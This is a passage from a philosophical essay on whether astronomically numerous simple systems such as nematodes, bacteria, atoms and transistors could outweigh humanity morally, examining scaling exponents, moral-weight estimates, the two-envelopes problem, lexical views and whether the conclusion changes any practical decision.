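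More research may not reduce the remaining credence much. The best evidence for these theories comes from experiments in which a person is conscious of something in one condition and not in another. In a masking experiment, an arrow appears briefly and a second image follows it. Depending on the timing, people either see the arrow or report seeing nothing, although the unseen arrow still affects how fast they respond. Workspace theorists can point out that activity spreads more widely through the cortex when people see the arrow. This shows what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing in a human brain, but Doerig and his colleagues observe that small networks offer no such pairs of cases, because a two-neuron circuit has no conscious condition to compare with an unconscious one. An experimenter could become nearly certain of what makes an arrow visible to a person and still have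 only indirect grounds for saying that a memory cell is not conscious. A probability threshold would discard the remaining credence, but it would have the problems of any such cutoff.

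## Whether simpler systems matter too little to add up

Someone who cannot further lower their credence that a system is sentient can still dispute w, the welfare it would have if it were. Most of the calculations so far have used guesses for w, such as a millionth of a person's welfare for a transistor. But if welfare capacity shrinks faster than numbers grow as systems get simpler, the greater number of simple systems will not make up for the lower welfare of each.

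### The exponent at which humans come out ahead

Suppose that welfare capacity depends on complexity in a regular way. If c is the complexity of a simple system and C is that of a human by the same measure, a simple model is

w = (c ÷ C)^a

where a is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 1, something half as complex as a person has half the welfare capacity. With an exponent of 2 it has a quarter, and with an exponent of 0 every sentient thing has as much as a person. N systems together match H humans when N × (c ÷ C)^a = H. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the break-even exponent:

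a = log(N ÷ H) ÷ log(C ÷ c)

If the true exponent is higher than this, humans count for more.

The soil contains about 4.9 × 10^20 nematodes, or about 6 × 10^10 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose each nematode has 302 neurons and each person has 86 billion, about 2.8 × 10^8 times as many. If an individual's moral weight is proportional to its neuron count raised to some exponent, nematodes and people have equal total weight when that exponent is 1.27. This is the logarithm of the first ratio (10.78) divided by the logarithm of the second (8.45).

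Atoms have no neurons, but we can measure size in atoms instead and count a person as 10^28. The observable universe contains about 10^70 hydrogen atoms per person, so if moral weight scales as a power of size, atoms and people have equal total weight when the exponent is 70 ÷ 28 = 2.5. For the Earth's 10^50 atoms alone, or about 10^40 per person, the break-even exponent is about 1.4.

The table shows how many people each class would be equivalent to if all its members were sentient. To outweigh humanity, a class's figure must exceed 8.2 × 10^9, the number of people alive.

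| Scaling exponent | Soil nematodes | Atoms in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 4.9 × 10^20 | 10^80 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 2.9 × 10^16 | 10^66 |
| 1 (linear) | 1.7 × 10^12 | 10^52 |
| 2 (square) | 6,000 | 10^24 |
| 3 (cube) | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Allowing for doubt about sentience lowers the break-even exponent, but for atoms it falls only from 2.5 to 2.3, even at a credence of one in a million. A modest change in the exponent therefore matters more for atoms than a huge change in the credence.

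Transistors are easier to outweigh. If we generously treat a transistor as equal to one neuron, linear scaling makes the 1.3 × 10^22 transistors manufactured through 2018 equivalent to 150 billion people, assuming they are all sentient. At a credence of one in a million, they count for only 150,000 people. The credence would have to be about 5% for them to match humanity.

Welfare capacity might also grow exponentially, say by doubling with each extra neuron. Nematodes would then count for practically nothing, but so would most people. Someone with 33 more neurons than everyone else would have 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) times the welfare capacity of any other person, and so would outweigh the rest of humanity. An elephant, with some 257 billion neurons, would outweigh all humans combined. Tomasik raises this objection in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*.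 Small probabilities would also still dominate under exponential scaling because, as he adds, even the largest-brained animals would be unimportant next to a tiny chance of astronomically large minds.

The result also depends on the measure of complexity. Counting atoms ignores how a brain is organised, so a person comes out exactly as complex as gravel with the same number of atoms. If we count neurons instead, an atom scores zero and has no welfare capacity at any exponent above zero. The figure of 2.5 therefore favours atoms, because it uses a measure on which every atom scores above zero.

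### What the evidence from animals supports

The Moral Weight Project at Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of different species relative to humans. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst an individual can feel at one time. The researchers looked for traits that plausibly indicate a capacity for stronger feelings, and combined several models of how those traits relate to welfare. Their early estimates put a chicken's welfare range at 33% of a human's and a bee's at 7%, although a chicken has about 0.26% as many neurons as a human and a bee about 0.001%.

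These figures imply very flat scaling. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, found that an exponent of about 0.19 explains 79% of the variation in the estimates from the project's later book. With that exponent, the total welfare of soil nematodes is about 400 million times as large as humanity's in magnitude, and it is negative because Grilo guesses that their lives are bad. With his preferred exponent of 0.5, the ratio is still about 900,000. In his calculations, humans outweigh soil animals only if the exponent is at least 1.25.

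Neuron counts had little influence on the project's estimates, for reasons given in Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*. One argument for using them is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent. But few people think a child's pain matters less because the child scores lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence can also make pain easier to bear, as when a person tells herself it will soon be over.

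Another argument is that more neurons produce more feeling. Some studies link sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, but others link greater pain with lower brain volume. After hundreds of imaging experiments, researchers still cannot reliably identify pain from a brain scan. Abilities that matter to welfare might also require a large brain, but bees play and can recognise an object with one sense after learning it with another. Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts should be one factor among many.

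These are good reasons not to assume that an animal with half as many neurons feels half as much. They apply much less to a nematode, and hardly at all to a transistor, because the evidence comes from people and from animals with far larger brains. According to the same article, pain seems to require some representation of the body, a way of registering intensity and a connection to behaviour, all of which need a minimum amount of processing power. Welfare capacity could therefore fall slowly from humans to bees and then drop to zero, a pattern that no single exponent describes.

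### Extending the method to bacteria

Grilo worked out what the project's assumptions would imply for much simpler organisms. In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025), he started from a Rethink Priorities estimate that nematodes have a 6.8% chance of being sentient. He guessed that bacteria are 6.8% as likely to be sentient as nematodes, which gives bacteria a 0.46% chance.

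Grilo had figures for bacteria from two of the project's nine models, which put their welfare range at 0.0008 and 0.074 of a human's if they are sentient. He counted the other seven models as zero, so the average was 0.0083. Multiplying that by the chance that bacteria are sentient gives 3.9 × 10^-5 per bacterium. The Earth's 10^30 bacteria would then have nearly 5 × 10^15 times as much welfare at stake as humanity.

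Grilo thinks this figure is far too high. Nearly all of it comes from a model that gives equal weight to 37 traits related to pleasure and pain, regardless of how simple the organism is. If the researchers judge that an organism probably lacks a trait, the model still assigns a 12.5% chance that the organism has it. One such judgement is enough to give any organism 0.125 ÷ 37, or about 0.3%, of a human's welfare range.

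The philosopher Bob Fischer, who led the project, replied that its assumptions imply nothing about nematodes or microbes. He and his colleagues designed the models for animals they already had good evidence to consider sentient. He would not apply them where the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he admits he has no precise cutoff. Grilo asked why the method should cover silkworms, then, since Rethink Priorities had put their chance of sentience at 8.2%, barely above the 6.8% for nematodes. The project's later book leaves silkworms out.

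Fischer is right that a model built for chickens and bees is poor evidence about bacteria. But this leaves the welfare capacity of bacteria unknown and does not show that it is tiny. He also gave an example, which he did not endorse, to show that the method can produce low numbers. It assigned nematodes a 0.5% chance of sentience and an expected welfare range of 0.00027. Even with these figures, the soil's nematodes would be equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^17 people.

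### Minds within a brain

If 302 neurons are enough for a nematode to feel something, small groups of neurons inside a human brain might be hidden subjects too, as Coleman imagined his visual cortex to be. A human would then matter more relative to a nematode than the person's own experience suggests.

In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules set out an argument that they do. Its premises are that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that being part of a larger conscious system does not stop them from being conscious. Suppose we give each premise a credence of 0.2, and a human brain has room for 400 subjects the size of a chicken's brain. The expected number of subjects in a human is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

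The expected number of subjects grows quickly as the parts get smaller. A human brain could contain 8.6 million groups of 10,000 neurons, each with about as many neurons as some insects have. If we give each premise a credence of only 0.05, and the same to the claim that groups this small are conscious, we should still expect about 1,076 subjects per human. With credences of 0.2, the figure is nearly 69,000.

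Fischer and colleagues nevertheless think the hypothesis very unlikely. Many theories of consciousness only identify what accompanies reports of experience in whole human brains, so we cannot assume that a part of a brain with the same feature would be conscious by itself. In addition, a fruit fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, whereas a group of human neurons of the same size evolved to do one small job within a larger system, so there is no reason to expect the two to be organised alike.

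Even if the hypothesis is true, it does little to keep humans from being outweighed. Theories that allow tiny parts of a brain to be conscious also make tiny animals more likely to be conscious. If the parts do not overlap, their number grows at most in proportion to brain size, an exponent of 1. At that exponent, soil nematodes would still outweigh humanity by about 210 to 1. Atoms would also outweigh humanity, since all human bodies together contain less than a trillionth of the atoms on Earth.

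In a comment on this work, Roelofs objects that nothing justifies assuming that conscious parts do not overlap, and that without this assumption there may be no definite number of them. If every connected group of neurons counts separately, the number of conscious parts could grow exponentially with brain size. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules points out that even a small credence in sufficiently fast growth could make one whale outweigh all living humans. He considers this absurd and doubts that a brain and the same brain minus one neuron should count as two subjects.

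### Why the flattest hypothesis dominates

Nobody knows the true exponent, and averaging over the possibilities favours simple systems. Suppose someone gives a 90% credence to an exponent of 2 for nematodes, 9% to an exponent of 1 and 1% to an exponent of 0.5. Using the figures in the table, the three possibilities contribute:

- 0.9 × 6,000 = 5,400 people
- 0.09 × 1.7 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^11 people
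- 0.01 × 2.9 × 10^16 = 2.9 × 10^14 people

The total is about 35,000 times the number of people alive, and more than 99.9% of it comes from the hypothesis she thinks only 1% likely. A single exponent of 0.74 would give the same average, although she is 99% confident that the exponent is at least 1. This happens because a flat hypothesis can raise the nematodes' total by many orders of magnitude, whereas a steep one can at most reduce it to zero.

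The effect is even stronger for atoms. If someone is certain that the exponent is 3, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is 2, the atoms in the observable universe still count for as much as a trillion people in expectation. For humanity to outweigh the atoms, that person's credence would have to be below about 10^-14 for an exponent of 2 and below about 10^-42 for linear scaling.

St. Jules gives a reason to take flat hypotheses seriously by suggesting that the intensity of suffering might depend on how much of an animal's own attention it takes up. A chicken in agony might then suffer as intensely as a human in agony, because the pain takes up all of each one's attention. This is plausible for chickens, but much less convincing for a system with only one thing to respond to, such as an electron, which would reach the maximum intensity whenever it repelled another electron.

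Tomasik's estimate for bacteria shows that even a small chance of near-equal moral weight can be enough to give simple systems an enormous total weight. In *Bacteria, plants, and graded sentience*, published on Reducing Suffering, he says that he cannot reasonably put the probability of bacterial sentience below about 10^-8. If bacteria are sentient, he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that he would give each one a weight within one or two orders of magnitude of a large animal's. He therefore multiplies the number of bacteria, which he takes to be 5 × 10^30, by 10^-12, and they still count for as much as 5 × 10^18 humans.

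### Changing the unit reverses the result

All these averages use a human as the fixed unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the result, as it did with Tomasik's two views of an atom's importance. The two-envelopes problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, so on average it should contain 1.25 times as much, and you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

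The mistake is easy to see with money. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose you $10. The reasoning goes wrong because it uses "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, even though that amount is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

Uncertainty about the scaling exponent produces the same reversal. Suppose someone thinks exponents of 2 and 3 are equally likely for atoms. An atom then has either 10^-56 or 10^-84 of a human's welfare capacity. The table compares 10^80 atoms with humanity, rounded up to 10^10 people.

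| | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All atoms, if one human = 1 | 10^24 | 10^-4 | 5 × 10^23 |
| All humans, if one human = 1 | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| All atoms, if one atom = 1 | 10^80 | 10^80 | 10^80 |
| All humans, if one atom = 1 | 10^66 | 10^94 | 5 × 10^93 |

For each exponent, the answer is the same in both units. Only the average over the exponents depends on the unit. It favours atoms by a factor of about 5 × 10^13 when the unit is a human, and humans by the same factor when the unit is an atom.

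Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is about facts but not if it is about values. Suppose we decide that happiness consists of the firing of certain neurons. We measure it in a human and call the amount 1, but we think two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected happiness is 1.25, so making them happy is the better choice, and nothing reverses this because the numbers measure a real quantity.

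Suppose we know all the facts but are torn equally between two moral views, one on which two elephants matter half as much as a human and one on which they matter twice as much. If a human counts as 1 on both views, the elephants average 1.25 and matter more than the human. Multiplying every value on the first view by 1,000 would not change what that view recommends, but the human would then average 500.5 and the elephants 251. No fact determines which scale is correct, so Reducing Suffering advises against averaging across moral views at all.

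Tomasik applies this to his own work on physics. He rejects the wager that, because there would be vastly more suffering in the universe if particles mattered, we should act as if they do. One could equally argue, he replies, that far more is at stake in human lives if humans matter vastly more than particles. He still accepts the argument from the number of particles, because it uses a single fixed value for an atom relative to a human.

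This substantial concession means that the argument from numbers no longer gives an undecided person a reason to favor atoms, though it still works for someone who has settled on a value for atoms above 10^-70 of a human's. The concession also undermines Tomasik's estimate for bacteria, which depends partly on a 1% chance that he would come to value them almost as much as large animals.

As an alternative to averaging, Tomasik imagines a moral parliament, in which each view controls a share of a person's resources and can bargain with the others. In his essay on physics at Reducing Suffering, he suggests giving about a quarter of one's resources to the most speculative possibilities, including suffering in physics, so that atoms would get some attention but not all of it.

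Another option is to put every moral view on the same scale, with its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, so that the size of the stakes no longer decides the matter. In the example with exponents of 2 and 3, helping all the atoms and helping all the humans would then tie, and a slightly higher credence in an exponent of 3 would favour humans. But Tomasik points out that under this rule, someone with a decent credence that only her own welfare matters should probably be selfish, since improving her own life is much easier than improving everyone's.

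### The case for using humans as the unit

St. Jules argues that we should keep the value of human welfare fixed, because we know from our own experience that suffering matters. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion does not make a toothache any less bad. How much a chicken matters depends on how far it shares whatever makes our own suffering bad, which is a question of fact. He compares learning that a chicken shares it to discovering that ice is water, which shows that there is more water than we thought without changing the value of the water we already knew about.

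He illustrates the choice with an example from Holden Karnofsky, who raised the problem in 2018 while deciding how to divide charitable grants between people and animals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human, and a 50% chance that it does not matter at all. If a human is the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If a chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and the astronomical number dominates the average, so helping the people is better.

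The chicken-based calculation fails if chickens might not matter at all, because it then requires dividing by zero. This objection is even stronger against using atoms as the unit. Almost everyone who gives a tiny credence to atoms being sentient thinks it overwhelmingly likely that an atom has no welfare, and something that probably has no welfare cannot be the unit for measuring the welfare of everything else.

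Fixing the human unit therefore removes an obstacle to the swamping argument. If the uncertainty about an atom's welfare is factual, the averages that favour atoms are legitimate, and the flattest hypothesis dominates again. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* similarly concludes that Tomasik's objection does not undermine the Moral Weight Project, though it accepts that some ways of averaging are mistaken.

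St. Jules acknowledges that the solution has limits. People may not know how bad one of their own pains is compared with another, or how an unpleasant feeling compares with a frustrated preference, so even human welfare may not provide a single unit. The solution also does not help someone who shares Tomasik's graded view of sentience. For that person, choosing between exponents means choosing between values, and there may be no correct average.

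### Whether tiny harms add up at all

One could also grant that every atom has some welfare but deny that enough small amounts can outweigh a large one. Vinding mentions a lexical view, on which no amount of "micro-discomfort" in electrons or bacteria could be worse than one instance of extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by first letter and use later letters only to break ties. The view likewise compares extreme suffering first and considers lesser discomfort only when the extreme suffering is equal.

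If atoms suffer only mildly, the view stops the argument at its third premise, whatever the number of atoms and whatever the exponent. But we also have to consider the chance that they suffer extremely. If someone has a credence of 10^-60 that every hydrogen atom suffers extremely, the expected number of atoms in extreme suffering is 10^20. On a lexical view that compares expected amounts of extreme suffering, those atoms would still outweigh humanity. To prevent this, her credence that atoms suffer extremely would have to be below 10^-70. Such near-certainty is easier to defend about extreme suffering than about any suffering at all, but it is still a very demanding requirement.

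Lexical views also make it hard to say where to draw the line. We could list pains from torture to a barely noticeable itch, each only slightly milder than the one before. A lexical view implies that somewhere on the list, one case of a pain is worse than any number of cases of the next. Some people accept this because they find it even harder to believe that enough itches could be worse than torture.

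Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers a related principle that no number of benefits can outweigh another individual's benefit if each is tiny by comparison. This explains why many people would save one life rather than relieve any number of mild headaches. It also implies that we should save one human rather than any number of animals with very small welfare ranges.

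Lohmar rejects the principle by imagining beings whose welfare ranges are far larger than ours. Suppose we could save either a billion humans or one such being, who would benefit a million times as much as any human can. Saving the humans would do about a thousand times as much good in total. Yet each human's benefit is tiny compared with that being's, so the principle implies that we should let the billion humans die. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong, and concludes that we cannot use the principle to give ourselves absolute priority over simpler animals.

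This argument is strong because it puts us in the position of the lesser being. A human life does not become trivial because a greater being exists, even though we find it natural to dismiss small benefits to others. One can still hold that headaches are different, since a headache is a minor matter for the person who has it, whereas saving an animal's life may give that animal nearly everything it could have. An atom's welfare, if it has any, may be closer to the headache, since nobody knows of anything that would count as giving an atom nearly everything it could have.

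The philosopher John Nolt has argued that no living thing's welfare is infinitely greater than another's. He starts from biocentrism, the view that every organism has a good of its own, whether or not it is sentient. He accepts that human welfare is vastly greater than that of bacteria, but holds that evolutionary history rules out an infinite gap. Humans descend from microbes through a finite number of generations, so if each generation's welfare was at most a finite multiple of the last, the total difference must be finite too. Some very large number of bacteria would therefore together have at least as much welfare as a human.

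A defender of the lexical view could reply that some ancestor was the first to be capable of extreme suffering. That would be a sharp break in moral importance even if the change in the brain was small. Nolt also assumes that bacteria have some welfare, and his argument gives no reason to think that thermostats or atoms do.

Even if some finite number of simple organisms would matter as much as one human, there may not be enough of them to outweigh humanity. This could be true even of bacteria, which outnumber humans by about 10^20 to one. If a bacterium has 10^-25 of a human's welfare, it would take 10^25 of them to match one person, and all the bacteria on Earth would count for only about 100,000 people.

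## Whether the conclusion changes what anyone should do

Atoms or transistors could hold most of the world's expected welfare without giving anyone a reason to act for their sake. Similarly, most of the Earth's gold is in its core, but jewellers have no reason to plan around it because they cannot reach it. To show that simple systems should govern our choices, a defender of the swamping argument must also show that some available option is better for those systems than another.

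Suppose a change would either raise or lower the welfare of each sentient system it affects by w. Compared with doing nothing, the change has an expected value of

n × p × w × (chance that it helps − chance that it harms)

Here p is still the credence that the systems are sentient, but n counts only the systems that the change affects. The product is zero if help and harm are equally likely, however large the other factors are.

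### When help and harm are equally likely

Tomasik relied on such a balance in 2006 when he suggested that our actions have no expected effect on rocks. His essay on physics at Reducing Suffering quotes a similar reply from Arepo, a commenter on the utilitarian forum Felicifia. Arepo argued that if grains of sand feel pain even though evolution gave them no reason to, we cannot predict how or why they feel it, and we should assign equal expected value to the possibilities we know nothing about. The possible effects on atoms then cancel out in every decision, however many atoms there are.

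Tomasik later objected that more thought might reveal an imbalance. He also suspects "motivated stopping", in which people stop looking for practical implications because they don't want to spend their lives helping atoms.

The balance would have to be extremely precise. The earlier figures for atoms included a one-in-400 chance that particles are sentient and 10^-35 of a human's welfare for each sentient atom. On those figures, the Earth's 10^50 atoms have as much welfare at stake as 2.5 trillion people. Suppose a future civilisation could start some process in all of them. If the chance that it is painful is 50.0001%, the expected harm is

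2.5 × 10^12 × (0.500001 − 0.499999) = 5 × 10^6

Preventing the process would then be worth as much as the entire welfare of five million people. If the process affected the 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe, preventing it would be worth as much as the entire welfare of 5 × 10^36 people. Humanity's welfare would count for more only if the two chances differed by less than about 3 × 10^-33.

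A defender of cancellation can answer that 50% reflects having no reason to favour either side, so it isn't an estimate that might be slightly off. Someone who knows only that one of two identical boxes contains a prize should give each box a probability of 50%. She may expect a closer look to favour one box, but she has no reason to move from 50% until she knows which. Similarly, the prospect that further thought would reveal an imbalance in matter doesn't tell us which way to act now. Tomasik's objection therefore supports more research, but it supports acting for atoms only once someone has a reason to lean in a particular direction.

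Tomasik notes that some Buddhists regard both craving and aversion as suffering, and that Schopenhauer saw even gravity and electricity as forms of endless desire. On these views, attraction is no more pleasant for an electron than repulsion, and a world with less physical activity would contain less suffering.

Tomasik also points out that possible pain and pleasure don't cancel out for anyone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness. Suppose a unit of suffering counts twice as much as a unit of happiness. A process that is equally likely to be painful or pleasant then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 per unit of welfare at stake. This effect is 250,000 times as large as the effect of the 50.0001% lean, and it doesn't depend on knowing what electrons feel.

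However, the asymmetry only gives a reason to have fewer experiences in total. If a civilisation must choose between two processes that are equally likely to be painful and have the same amount at stake, both score −0.5 and the choice makes no expected difference. The asymmetry therefore matters only if someone can reduce the amount of experience in matter, and Tomasik isn't sure anyone can. He suggests that sentience in physics might depend directly on energy, in which case conservation of energy would keep the total fixed.

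### How much matter a choice affects

Even if atoms are slightly more likely to have one kind of feeling than the other, a person can affect only a tiny fraction of the atoms that exist. A litre of water contains about 10^26 atoms. On the figures above, if there is a 50.0001% chance that heating is painful, boiling the litre does as much expected harm to its atoms as the loss of 5 × 10^-18 of one person's welfare. The atmosphere contains roughly 2 × 10^44 atoms, and warming all of it would matter as much as the welfare of ten people. Climate change has far larger effects on humans and animals, so on these figures nobody would need to revise a climate policy to account for the atoms in the air.

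These results would change if each atom had much more welfare. At 10^-25 of a human's welfare per atom, warming the atmosphere would matter as much as 100 billion people. But the calculation shows that the right test for a decision is to compare the atoms it affects with the people it affects, rather than all atoms with all people.

Tomasik therefore considers the far future, when a superintelligent civilisation might change physics on a large scale. If processes in the sun were more painful than those in asteroids, for example, such a civilisation could try to turn solar matter into heavier elements sooner. He doubts that anyone could manage the welfare of every atom individually, since the manager would also have to be made of many atoms. He also says that asking which physical processes involve more suffering seems almost absurd at present.

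Tomasik's most drastic example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of space with different physical constants expands at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. He uses it to show that physics may offer ways to affect matter that nobody has thought of. He does not recommend it, because it would destroy almost everything people value and the new space might contain more suffering than the old. Anyone who relies on such undiscovered options still has to guess whether they would make things better, and Tomasik acknowledges that intelligent beings might instead make the universe livelier and increase the suffering in it.

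### What panpsychists would have to do differently

Gottlieb and Fischer argue that electrons could matter morally without giving us any reason to act differently. Everything we do changes the paths of countless electrons, but it doesn't follow that we change their welfare. A more plausible way to affect their welfare is pair annihilation, in which an electron collides with its antiparticle, a positron, and the two become photons. If this kills the electron, and if death is good or bad depending on the future it prevents, then the collision either benefits or harms the electron. Nobody can say which, because nobody knows whether electrons have good lives.

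If pain is bad for every being that can feel it, it would be bad for a sentient electron, but we don't know which events would cause an electron pain. We may be unable to imagine a bat's experience, but we know that cutting off its wings would hurt it. If eels avoided one another as electrons do, we could infer from their evolution and physiology that they disliked being close together. We have nothing comparable to support that inference about electrons. Gottlieb and Fischer liken electrons to sentient aliens so far away that nothing we do could ever affect them.

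Roelofs and Kuske think this makes the result merely "disquieting" rather than radical. Beings that matter would be all around us, and our actions might be wonderful or terrible for them, but we could only carry on as before.

One could object that, with so many electrons, we should spend enormous sums finding out what is good for them. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that this assumes we must maximise expected value, and that nobody knows how to begin such research. Their reply shows that ignorance alone doesn't defeat the swamping argument. In the example of the civilisation, knowing whether the process was pleasant would be worth 1.25 trillion people on average, because in half of cases the process would be worth starting. Research with one chance in a billion of settling the question in time would still be worth 1,250 people. To dismiss such research, we would need to ignore probabilities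 below some cutoff or have a reason to think that the chance of success is far smaller.

Sebo argues that we can leave microbes out of our decisions if we have no knowledge of their welfare and no power over it. If we have very little of each, we must add another small factor to the calculation, which may or may not change the result. We seem to have very little rather than none, because biologists know what keeps a bacterium intact and what destroys it, though not whether its life is worth living. We lack even this rough guide to the welfare of electrons.

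Sebo also notes that our knowledge and power can grow, and he recommends working now to build both, along with the political will to use them. He also recommends giving small animals much more consideration than we do now. But he suspects that a utilitarian could still put people first for now, because what happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the long run and how well they live. So someone who accepts the swamping argument could still spend her life reducing the risk of human extinction.

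Other kinds of panpsychism have clearer practical consequences. Zakeri (2024), in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?*, agrees that conscious particles would give us no new duties, but he also considers the view that the universe and all physical objects are conscious. He argues that if the universe's pleasure and pain include those of the beings within it, we can improve its welfare by helping animals and plants. For animals, this mostly adds a reason to do what their own suffering already gives us reason to do. He thinks we can tell to some extent what harms a plant, so cutting a tree's branches without good reason would be wrong, but he finds no duties to inanimate objects.

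The panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff said in The Panpsycast's *An Extract from Episode 25, Philip Goff and David Papineau Debate* that panpsychism had affected his ethical life in only one way, by stopping him from being vegetarian. In a later book, quoted by Roelofs and Kuske, he argued that if plants are sentient too, people who refuse to kill sentient creatures have nothing left to eat. The argument is weak even if plants are sentient, because farm animals usually eat far more plants than a person would need to eat directly. Someone worried about plants therefore has an additional reason to avoid meat.

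We can affect electrons but don't know what is good for them. Coleman describes the opposite problem with Vincent, the supposed subject in Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent can explain what is wrong with his life, but nobody can give him a body of his own without killing Coleman. Vincent enjoys reading, and some of what he sees revolts him, so Coleman could choose more carefully what to look at. Even someone certain that Vincent suffers could do little more to help him.

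### Programs, rewards and the off switch

Computation seems more promising, because people decide how many programs to run and can inspect every number inside them. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik adapts three rules from research on laboratory animals, proposing that researchers replace reinforcement learners with programs less like a creature with feelings, reduce the number they run, and refine the algorithms to be more humane. For video games, he suggests training the characters before release so they don't keep learning from punishment while people play.

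To refine the algorithms, we need to know what is unpleasant for a program, and we can't tell this from the reward alone, as the simulated mouse showed. Tomasik considers whether a program's wish to continue could separate good experience from bad. An agent that could end its own run would try to do so when it expected only negative rewards and try to keep going when it expected positive ones. But he observes that he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure if he knew exactly when he would die, and a simple program has no concept of death.

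He prefers to distinguish states that an agent seeks from states that it avoids, but this distinction is also ambiguous in simple cases. One program balances a pole on a moving cart, receiving a reward of 0 until the pole falls and −1 when it does. The program could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one, and its code is the same either way. Someone with complete access to a program's workings is therefore as uncertain about its welfare as about an electron's.

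Someone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness has a reason to run fewer programs that might be sentient, even without knowing how to help them. Programs, unlike matter, are easy to stop. But there are too few of them for this to have much effect. All the AI chips of 2025 could have run about 10^13 simple learners. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and a millionth of a person's welfare, together they would count for as much as ten people, even if we knew exactly how to help them.

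Transistors are more numerous, and people can switch them off. The same guesses give the 1.3 × 10^22 transistors made up to 2018 the weight of 13 billion people. Suppose all of them were still running, with a 50.0001% chance that running is painful for a sentient transistor and a 49.9999% chance that it is pleasant. The benefit of turning them all off would have the weight of 26,000 people, far less than the harm to everyone who depends on hospitals, banks and power grids. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, the benefit would have the weight of 6.5 billion people, close to the number alive.

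That second figure assumes that a transistor feels nothing when it is off. If a transistor could feel something while switching, it is unclear why it could not also feel something while blocking a current or sitting without power. Someone who has no idea which state is worse should expect no benefit from turning off the computers.

### Wagers on the other side

Acting on the swamping argument could also do harm. Vinding raises the possibility that time spent on suffering in electrons or bacteria increases extreme suffering overall. It might distract people from more important problems, or make those who work to reduce suffering look absurd. He doesn't claim that it has these effects, only that anyone who takes one remote possibility seriously should take others seriously too.

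He makes the same point about Pascal's wager. Believing in God might slightly raise the chance that future people create infinitely many universes containing copies of you who are tortured for life. Once we consider possibilities like this, the wager no longer has an obvious answer.

Vinding's main alternative is a future in which astronomical numbers of beings suffer in ways that anyone would recognise as torment. He considers this risk less speculative than suffering in simple systems and more likely to involve the worst kinds of suffering. Suppose research on atoms is worth the 1,250 people calculated earlier, but has one chance in a trillion of causing a future with 10^20 tormented minds, each suffering as much as a human could. The expected harm is equivalent to the torment of 100 million people, so the research would be a mistake.

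The one-in-a-trillion figure is as much a guess as the figures it is set against. Someone else could reverse the result by supposing that the research makes such a future less likely. Counter-wagers therefore show that a person who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can keep reversing her conclusion, depending on which possibility she thought of last. They don't show that the considerations cancel exactly.

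Tomasik agrees that such wagers are brittle and says that nobody should take them at face value. He takes the argument about physics more seriously because it seems to follow from his other beliefs, including his graded view of consciousness, rather than being one arbitrary possibility among countless others. That connection to his other beliefs doesn't answer Vinding's point about opportunity costs, because Tomasik's beliefs also imply a risk that people will create vast numbers of suffering minds.

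### How Tomasik divides his effort

The writer who has defended suffering in physics at greatest length doesn't give it most of his attention. In his essay on the subject, Tomasik suggests the following division of resources as plausible:

| Share | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 10% | Clearly important suffering, such as that of higher animals, especially in nature |
| 25% | Insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain but whose numbers are vast |
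| 40% | Digital minds that may exist in the far future |
| 25% | The most speculative possibilities, including suffering in physics |

If he maximised expected value using his argument about vacuum fluctuations, he would devote everything to physics. Instead, he treats the four concerns like parties in the moral parliament described earlier, where each party concedes on issues that matter less to it in return for gains on issues that matter more. This lets him think about physics without worrying that the argument will lead him away from animals.

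He chose the percentages by judgement and didn't derive them from the number of atoms or the probability that they suffer. A person who gave physics 1% or nothing would disagree with him about the weight of that concern, but would not have made an arithmetical mistake. His example of work in the last category is writing the essay itself, because he knows of no intervention that would make an atom better off.

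He is also unsure whether people focused on reducing suffering should encourage others to care about physics. If most people came to believe that matter contains more suffering than happiness, they might try to reduce the amount of matter or make it less active. People focused on reducing suffering could also influence how later generations think about the subject by raising it early. If future superintelligences would discover the issue anyway, discussing it now might do little harm and improve present decisions.

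Most people don't give suffering the extra weight that Tomasik does. He thinks someone with average values would be about as likely to conclude that happiness outweighs suffering in physics as the reverse. Someone who concluded that happiness outweighs suffering might want to create as much physical activity as possible, and people who value complexity or beauty for its own sake might agree. Tomasik thinks it is plausibly easier to create more physics than to remove what exists, so persuading people to care about atoms could increase the suffering he wants to prevent. He is unsure how these considerations balance overall.

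## When an absurd conclusion refutes an argument

Tomasik devotes some of his effort to suffering in physics. Many people would devote none, and some would say that such a strange conclusion shows there is a mistake in the argument. Nobody knows how to help an atom, so the two sides rarely have to act on their disagreement.

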